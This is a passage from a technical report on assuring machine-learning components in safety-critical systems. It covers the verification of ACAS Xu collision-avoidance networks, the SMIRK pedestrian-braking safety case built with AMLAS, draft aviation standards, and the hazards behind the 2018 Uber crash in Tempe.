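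For the underwater vehicle, the estimates suggest that adversarial training makes the network more reliable, even though it lowers the usual detection scores. The network's average precision, a score that combines false alarms and misses, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on test data, and from 0.911 to 0.715 for the docking cage. The team repeated the comparison with a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Its average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for one-way signs. The estimates for this robot showed that adversarial training can make a network less reliable if the network loses too much ordinary accuracy.

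An overall error rate hides such differences, so analysts would do better to estimate a separate rate for each hazard. A vehicle that mistakes a barrel for a canister may carry on safely, but one that fails to recognise a pipe may hit it. Dong and colleagues say only safety-relevant mistakes should count, and the fault tree shows which ones those are.

Dong and colleagues deal with dependent images by counting only the one in which an object first comes into view. Each object then provides a single trial, which avoids the problem with Pai's 12 images. But their estimate therefore covers only the initial classification. The vehicle also has to locate the object, detect it in time and keep track of it, and they leave reliability measures for these three functions to future work. A fault tree that includes only the classification error would understate the risk of coming too close.

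Once all the basic events have probabilities, analysts can calculate the probability of the top event. If it is too high, they can look for the improvement that would help most, retrain the network or change another part of the vehicle, and repeat the assessment.

### Aviation guidance still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers Level 1 applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, in which people and machines work as a team. The No Entry alert would probably be Level 1. Pai expects the paper to inform future rules and notes that it proposes to link the performance of learned models to numerical safety objectives. The paper does not explain how to make that link, and Pai's method is meant to fill this gap. EASA also oversaw MLEAP, a two-year research project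 in which Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to show that developers had trained a model properly.

The industry standard is still unfinished. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International, a US engineering standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its members come from companies, aviation authorities and universities. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and is meant to cover the development and assurance of aviation systems that contain machine learning. The committee has already drawn on parts of Pai's work.

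EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

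A separate volume of supporting information and another on use cases are planned for June 2027, as is a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Until the standard appears, a manufacturer that wants to certify a sign detector has to agree with the authority, case by case, on how its test results relate to the safety target.

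## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, engineers computed the right answers in advance and stored them in a large table. Researchers later trained small neural networks to imitate the table, so testers can score the networks against it without first having people label data, as they must for a sign detector. The networks take only a few numbers as input, which makes it possible to prove mathematical properties of them, and a proof can cover inputs that no tester would think to try.

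### How the table works

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. It follows hand-written rules. Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS began to issue too many needless alerts as air traffic grew, and that changing any rule can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and most of the research concerns the part that advises turns.

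The logic has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to one's own, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It has five possible outputs. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second), each to the left or right.

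Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. They divide possible situations into a grid and assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A probabilistic model describes how the intruder may accelerate and how late the pilot may respond. For each situation one step before the end, the computer averages the penalties of what could happen next under each advisory and records the results. It then moves back another step and repeats the calculation.

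Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for a turn advisory. If flying straight on carries a 5% chance of collision and turning carries a 1% chance, the expected penalties are 50 and 11, so the turn has the better score in the table. If the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so giving no alert has the better score. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table, interpolates between neighbouring grid points and picks the advisory with the best score.

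### From gigabytes to megabytes

The table is too big for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes, and that the turn table still exceeds two gigabytes after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) cut the storage by a factor of 1,000 by training neural networks to approximate the table. The best-known version divides the table among 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units, with about 13,300 parameters. All 45 fit into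 less than three megabytes.

Julian and colleagues found that, in simulation, the networks made the system safer and more efficient than the table did. But a network can give a wrong answer at a point where the table gives a right one, and an average over simulations may not show the error.

### Proofs about single advisories

*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used mathematical proof to look for such errors. Each hidden unit in the networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which of the 300 units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks a given rule. But there are 2³⁰⁰ such choices, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

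Reluplex searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated region, including those between grid points. The tool extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. It lets units temporarily hold inconsistent values, repairs them as it searches, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs to a unit keep failing. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough.

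The team checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 and 4: with an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | All proved |
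| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 for each | All proved |
| 7: with large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8: with large vertical separation and a previous weak left, the network advises weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five without an answer. The checks of property 1 took more than four days of computing.

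The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real error, at an input where the network's output did not match the table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

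Ten properties cover only a small part of what the table specifies, and it is easy to write a bad one. Correct logic would violate the reasonable-sounding rule "always alert when a collision is imminent" in an example from Sydney Katz and colleagues, where the best policy issues no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending can prevent it.

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers round them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and rebuilt its equations whenever the accumulated error exceeded one in a million, but Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The computer on the aircraft also rounds, perhaps differently from the one that ran the proof. If two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding can determine which way the aircraft turns.

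Nine years later this is still a problem. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that earlier rounds of this annual contest for verification tools allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. In principle, the judges could therefore count both answers as correct when one tool proved a property and another refuted it. The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly, and they fix the software on which the judges run the network. The organisers admit that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

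### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

None of these properties shows how much safer an aircraft is with the system on board. For that, engineers simulate encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. They summarise the result as a risk ratio:

Risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

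A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that it does harm.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) gives a risk ratio of 1.61% for version 7.0 of TCAS when both aircraft have it and both crews follow its advice. The figure comes from a study of 500,000 simulated encounters. The risk ratio is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it. If 10,000 encounters would end in a near mid-air collision when neither aircraft has a system, 161 would with TCAS on both. Version 7.1 lowered the ratio to 1.59%, which would prevent two more. The benefit is much smaller if only one aircraft has TCAS. Sydney Katz and colleagues cite an eightfold reduction in risk in that case, which would leave 1,250 of the 10,000.

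To get a rate for a fault tree, an analyst has to multiply the ratio by the rate at which near mid-air collisions would occur without the system. If that rate were one per million flight hours, a ratio of 1.61% would reduce it to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, which serves as the operational profile. The encounter models for ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Analysts extract encounters from the tracks and fit two linked statistical models, one for how an encounter begins and one for how it changes from moment to moment. The models must preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. When air traffic control guides both aircraft, their movements depend on each other, so the model must generate them together. If there is too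 little data, as there may be for new types of aircraft, modellers have to rely on expert judgment.

A collision avoidance system can have a good risk ratio and still cause collisions. The 161 collisions in the example could all be ones that TCAS failed to prevent, or they could be 100 that it failed to prevent and 61 that it caused. The risk ratio is the same in both cases, but a regulator would want to know about the collisions that TCAS caused.

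### Following the whole encounter

Properties such as "turn if the intruder is straight ahead" concern one output at one instant, so proving all of them would not show that the aircraft stay apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop of advisories and aircraft motion, in which the networks issue a new advisory every second, and found collisions.

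The analysis made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran started from all possible near-collisions, divided into about 1.27 million groups, and worked backwards one second at a time to find the earlier positions and advisories that could have led to them. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the inputs to a grid before running the networks. If a chain of steps reached back to a point where the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles, they had found an encounter that begins safely and ends in a near-collision. They then replayed that encounter on the original networks without rounding.

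The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft started to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get clear in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn back into it. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

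They also searched for the failures by random simulation, running 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 failures on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain no failure. The rare failures that such a batch misses may share a cause that engineers could fix.

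When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they were able to prove that no collision could occur, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But airliners normally cruise more slowly than this, so the result excludes most of the aircraft that might use the system. The proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs. A manufacturer could install the rounding step on the aircraft, with some loss of performance, so that the proof covered the logic used in flight, but it would still assume perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

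### The table as a fallback

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid design that keeps the original table wherever the network might contradict it. The table's grid lines divide the input space into boxes. For each box, verification tools work out every advisory the network could give inside it. If the tools cannot confirm that the table could also give all of those advisories in that box, the designers store that box's piece of the table. In flight, a check module uses the stored piece for the current box if there is one, and otherwise runs the network.

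The team tried this for two aircraft at the same altitude, each at a fixed speed, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate tool settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact tools needed two days or more for the rest. Christensen and colleagues report that the networks in the best versions agreed with the table about 95% of the time. Those networks occupied 122 to 218 megabytes, while the stored pieces of the table took up less than 0.2 megabytes. The average agreement makes the networks look better than they are, because at long range the answer is nearly always "clear of conflict". Damour and colleagues found that accuracy fell at short range, where mistakes matter most.

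Unusually, they trained and evaluated the networks on the same data and welcomed overfitting. The table contains the whole specification, so the closer a network comes to memorising it, the better. Testing on the training data would be a serious flaw for a network that processes camera images, because it would show nothing about how the network handles new images.

With the hybrid design, the safety case no longer has to show that the network is accurate enough, because the system uses the table wherever the network is known to be wrong. A poor network means the system has to use the table in more cases, but it does not make the aircraft less safe. The safety case depends instead on the verification tools, the check module and the table. The check module is ordinary software. It works from a list of errors compiled before take-off, unlike a monitor that limits a learned flight controller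 in the air. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops this argument into reusable patterns for the aviation standard still in draft.

In about 13% of the boxes, the table gives more than one advisory, and the network may choose any of them, even if the table would choose another at that exact point. The fallback also preserves any fault in the table. The slow aircraft that could not get clear may be an example, since Bak and Tran suggest that the system needed a longer range. If a network improves on the table somewhere, as the early simulations suggested it could, the hybrid design treats the improvement as an error. Damour and colleagues added simulations of whole encounters to their safety case because they did not want to rely only on agreement with the table.

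### What newer methods can handle

Christensen and colleagues built hybrid systems for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored each wrong answer:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points (approximate) | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
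| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems would fit on current aircraft computers. EASA asks developers to bound how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to build it, and Christensen and colleagues argue that this gap is zero by construction for their system. That is true at the grid points. Between grid points, their system rounds to the nearest one while the original table interpolates, so the two can still give different advice in flight. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between grid points. The simplified turn system also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion points in each part of the turn table, compared with about 54,000 in the simplified one. The team does not present its sizes as estimates for a production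 system.

The network may not be necessary. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the table into a graph of yes-or-no tests that shares repeated parts. The graph reproduces the table exactly, uses much less memory and runs quickly on small onboard computers. This is a strong argument against using networks for this application, because there is no approximation error to find or correct and the safety case needs no evidence about machine learning.

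The networks remain useful as a benchmark. The 2026 competition included 186 checks of the ten original properties and allowed each tool 116 seconds per check, whereas the first attempts had taken from seconds to days. Some of the contest's newer problems are harder versions of old ones, including ACAS Xu problems. Researchers created them because many existing benchmarks had become too easy or were still too hard to separate the tools. The organisers also include problems with well-hidden counterexamples to detect tools that wrongly report a proof.

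Other work replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. Analysts can use these bounds directly in a fault tree, provided that the assumed distribution of inputs resembles real encounters.

### Why cameras are harder

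Pagetti (2022), who worked on the hybrid design, describes ACAS Xu as the simplest situation for certification because the networks stand in for a table whose answers everyone accepts as correct. Camera systems have no such table to fall back on, because a designer cannot store the correct answer for every image. The National Academies point out that nobody knows how to write a formal specification of what it means for an image to contain a car.

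Size is another obstacle. One image network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, whereas an ACAS Xu network has 13,300 parameters and five inputs. To make an object detector manageable, the competitors who proposed it replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known design, with a much smaller network and used images only 52 pixels wide.

The properties in these image problems are also narrow. Most require the answer to stay the same when each pixel changes by no more than a set amount. For the object detector, at least one box must still identify the same object with enough confidence. A proof of this kind for the runway-sign detector would cover slight noise in one photograph, but not low sun that washes out half the picture. One benchmark goes further by using a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the tools try to prove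 that the classifier labels all of them correctly. A proof would cover only the distortions that the second network can produce.

A classifier can also resist small pixel changes and still rely on the wrong features. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence. Changing each pixel slightly would not remove the snow. Developers of vision systems therefore have to rely on testing to find such mistakes and to estimate how often the system will be wrong across the conditions where people will use it.

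## Pedestrian detection for automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians relies on a neural network that processes camera images. How well the network must perform in tests depends on whether a human or the system is driving. SMIRK, a Swedish research system, brakes when a human driver has failed to. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was driving itself, with a human on board to catch its mistakes.

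### A brake that backs up a driver

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) published the full safety case for SMIRK's learned component, together with the code and the images. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They kept the operational design domain as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a country road, by day and in clear weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a steady pace.

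A radar tracks objects ahead. When an object is on course to hit the car within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check that the result is physically possible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If both checks pass, SMIRK brakes with full force.

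The team identified two hazards. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. A missed pedestrian may die, but the driver is watching the road and can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill by causing a rear-end collision, and the driver cannot counteract the braking. The conditions SMIRK is designed for do not include a car behind it, so this assessment makes most sense for real roads. Adjusting the detector's confidence threshold cannot reduce both hazards at once, because lowering it finds more pedestrians but also causes more ghost braking.

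### What each stage of AMLAS passes on

The safety case follows Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence for later stages and one piece of the safety argument. SMIRK's case contains 34 such items.

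| Stage | Evidence it passes on | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, whatever its technology | Brake for pedestrians on a collision course, and for nothing else |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness, with a review of them | Limits on misses, false alarms and position errors |
| 3. Data | Separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, with a record of their origin | 4,928 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a simple shape |
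| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | YOLOv5 and the check for unfamiliar pictures |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that had no influence on development | 208,884 images, tested by a separate company |
| 6. Deployment | Results from the complete system and a list of assumptions to monitor in use | 38 scripted encounters, each repeated with small random changes |

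After a bad result at any stage, the developers may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the model fails in rain, they may need more pictures taken in rain or a different requirement.

In Stage 3, the team checks whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. SMIRK's data had to show a road from the car's own camera position (relevant), include pedestrians at 10 to 100 metres (complete), represent both sexes and different ages (balanced), and have boxes no more than 10% larger than the person inside (accurate). Stage 6 matters because a model can change when engineers install it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small onboard computer that stores the network's weights less precisely than the computer used for training. The team then has to repeat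 the verification tests on the onboard computer.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its argument includes an explicit assumption that a wider safety process has found the vehicle's hazards and set the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers allocating those requirements to consider the people in the system, including their tendency to trust a machine too much (automation bias). The component can have easier targets if a person can catch its mistakes, but if the engineers overestimate that person's ability to do so, every later stage tests against targets that are too easy.

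SMIRK's numerical limits are weakly linked to its hazards. The main one, which requires the component to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team adapted the others from earlier research. Nobody derived these limits from an acceptable rate of deaths, whereas Pai derived the limit for the runway-sign detector from a rate per flight hour. Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

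### Filtering out unfamiliar objects

The detector learned from three simulated people and a cylinder. The verification set had three different people (a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker) and two different shapes, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers from Infotiv, a company that took no part in developing the model, led the tests:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
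|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised twice as many false alarms as allowed, and pyramids caused about half of them. SMIRK therefore depends on an autoencoder to filter out unfamiliar pictures. One half of this network compresses a picture to about 3% of its size, and the other half rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained almost entirely on pictures of pedestrians, so it rebuilds pedestrians well and other objects badly. SMIRK rejects a picture if the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds 0.004.

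The team needed several attempts to get the filter working. When they gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, it could recognise nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road changed the total reconstruction error too little. The team now cuts out the area around the detected object and stretches it to a standard shape. The filter is still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK ignores it for objects less than 10 metres away. Beyond that distance, if the filter rejects an object once, SMIRK will not brake for it, whatever later images show.

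The filter rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false alarms were distant children whom the detector had found but boxed inaccurately. A detection counts as correct in the tests only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes covers at least half of their combined area. Braking for an inaccurately boxed child would be the right response, so a false alarm in an image test is not always a case of ghost braking.

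But the filter also rejected real pedestrians, raising the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The miss rate stayed below the 7% limit, and the team concluded that the component met all its requirements.

That conclusion depends on which limit applies to sequences of images. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses the pedestrian in at most one image. The tables of results use 97% instead. With the filter, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which meets the limit in the tables but not the written one.

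The same figure shows that misses come in runs. The component with its filter misses about 2% of the images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share is six times as high.

### How an average hid the construction worker

AMLAS calls for robustness as well as average performance, and one of SMIRK's requirements is that the component recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Infotiv therefore divided the results into groups by distance, speed, sex and age. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group. The component missed children in 0.8% of images within 50 metres and in 24% beyond 80 metres, which is outside the range the requirements cover.

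The published counts also allow an estimate for each adult, because the verification set contains only one man and one woman:

| Figure | Misses within 50 m, detector alone | With the filter | Miss rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 46 | 249 | 0.8% |
| Businesswoman | Up to 74 | Up to 87 | Below 0.3% |
| Construction worker | Up to 54 | About 2,600 | About 8% |
| All | 165 | 2,927 | 3.2% |

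The construction worker accounts for nearly all the pedestrians that the filter rejected. His miss rate is about 8%, above the 7% limit, but the average is only 3.2% because the other two pedestrian figures have low rates. Borg and colleagues do not mention the problem. The likely cause is that the autoencoder was trained on people in casual and business clothes, so a man in work clothes differed from its training data. The problem is more serious because road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in the road.

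The detector alone found the worker almost every time, so a subgroup test of the detector would not have revealed the problem. It appears only in tests of the whole component, including the filter that the team added to prevent ghost braking. Balancing the data did not prevent it. The team chose the mix of men, women and children to resemble the people killed by vehicles in Sweden, with extra women to reduce possible bias, but did not include clothing in that comparison.

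The component is also weak at detecting pedestrians at the edge of the image, who are only partly visible. With the filter, it missed them in 226 of 1,031 images, or 22%. The team expected this and recorded it as a known weakness. It matters because a person who steps out close to the car enters the image from the edge.

Subgroup tests can cover only the groups that somebody thought of and has data for. The 208,884 verification images show only three different people in total. However many images of them the team adds, the results will provide little evidence about whether the system detects a different person wearing a raincoat.

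### Simulated encounters

In the last stage, the team connected the component to the simulated car and ran complete encounters. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. To reduce these, they used pairwise testing, which chooses a small set of cases in which every pair of values occurs at least once. This left 25 encounters with pedestrians, and the same method produced 13 with simple shapes.

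SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 encounters with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking made almost no difference. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. SMIRK never braked for a shape. The team then repeated every encounter with random changes of up to 10% in its parameters, and SMIRK again braked for every pedestrian and for no shape.

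These tests show that the parts work together and that the system is fast enough (it took at most 52 milliseconds to process an image). There were too few tests to establish a failure rate. Even if the 50 encounters with pedestrians were a random sample of real driving, the rule of three would only show that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of cases. Eight of the 50 involved the construction worker, and none revealed that the filter rejects him.

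The largest gap is between the simulator and a real road. Simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, and the background hardly changes apart from the clouds. The component has therefore never been tested on distinguishing a pedestrian from a signpost, a deer or a shadow, and its low false-alarm rate was measured on simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids. The radar is also simplified, so every pedestrian returns the same signal and every shape returns the signal of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they found in earlier work that very similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators. They believe the requirements would carry over to a real car, but expect the data and deployment stages to change the most.

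A developer could start to check whether simulator results hold for real footage by filming staged encounters on a test track, running the same encounters in the simulator and comparing the misses. SMIRK's safety case contains no such comparison, so its miss rates apply only to the simulator.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was approaching at 45 miles per hour, the speed limit. One operator sat behind the wheel. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board. Together with press accounts of its evidence, it gives this sequence:

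| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is playing a television show |
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | It reclassifies her as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 s | It determines that a collision is imminent, and holds back braking for one second |
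| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The system alerts the operator |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was roughly 100 metres away, early enough for the car to stop. A test that checked only for detection would have counted this as a success. But the system also had to classify her and predict her path. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the system reset its tracking each time it changed her classification, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Scoring the system on single images would not reveal that fault.

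IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from making extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. They had also ruled out emergency braking when it could soften a crash but not avoid it. In those situations, the design relied on the operator. Streetsblog (2019) reports that she braked one second after the car hit Herzberg.

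Braking would have helped even then. At about 40 miles per hour and 1.2 seconds from impact, the car was about 21 metres from Herzberg. Immediate braking at 6 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour, ignoring the short time brakes take to reach full force. SMIRK's designers instead chose to have their system brake even if a collision is unavoidable.

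Both teams rightly took ghost braking seriously, but both of their remedies could also prevent necessary braking. SMIRK's filter can rely on a driver who is steering and watching the road, whereas Uber's delay relied on a person who had had nothing to do for most of the 19 minutes since the trip began.

### The missing hazard analysis

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit that ran the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan.

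Uber knew that its system was unfinished and would make mistakes. The missing piece was a hazard analysis of the test operation as a whole, covering the car, the operator, the route and the company's supervision. It would have started from a hazard such as "the car does not slow down for a person in its path" and asked what else could prevent a death. On the night of the crash, the answers were:

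| Protection | Its state |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed by one second, and ruled out if it could not prevent the crash |
| The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Switched off whenever Uber's system was driving |
| The operator | Looking at her phone |
| A second operator | Removed less than five months earlier |
| Supervision of operators | A camera recorded them, but Uber rarely checked the recordings |

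Uber had reasons for some of these decisions. Streetsblog reports that Uber told investigators the Volvo's braking system was not compatible with its own. A new tablet had simplified the operator's task, which may have made a second person seem less necessary. But each decision removed a protection that the others relied on, leaving one person's attention as the only protection.

Human attention is also a poor last safeguard against rare failures. Suppose a test car needs its operator to intervene once every 1,000 miles. An operator who misses 1% of these interventions will allow one dangerous event every 100,000 miles on average, but an operator who misses 20% will allow one every 5,000 miles. The miss rate depends on the failure rate, because people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and describes the operator's long distraction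 as a typical effect of it. Improving the software may therefore make operators less reliable, so a team has to measure the reliability of both.

Uber could have tested the operators much as it could test the software. Recordings from the inward-facing camera would have shown how often they looked away and for how long. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so these measurements mattered as much as any score for the detector.

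After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored the operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's braking system switched on. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reports. That shows the new version can handle one encounter its developers had studied in detail, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle an unusual encounter they had not studied.

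In 2019 no federal rule required companies to submit a safety assessment before testing automated vehicles on public roads. The NTSB recommended requiring one. It also asked Arizona to make developers submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit.

### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. But the NTSB found no mechanical fault in the Volvo that contributed to the crash, and Uber's system suppressed braking as it was designed to. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm, in which nothing breaks but the system's design or performance is not good enough for the situation. Engineers often call the standard SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". It was still a draft when Borg and colleagues used it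 to set SMIRK's requirements.

The process starts with a risk analysis. If a risk is too high to accept, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose the weakness. They then test the system in known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is still too high, they change the system and repeat the process. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

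In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found, as quoted by Streetsblog, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Such crossings were easy to foresee, because a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path and signs told people not to cross there. On one day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch of road, though a nearby musical event may have raised the number. An operator looking at a phone is foreseeable misuse, so the analysis should have included that too.

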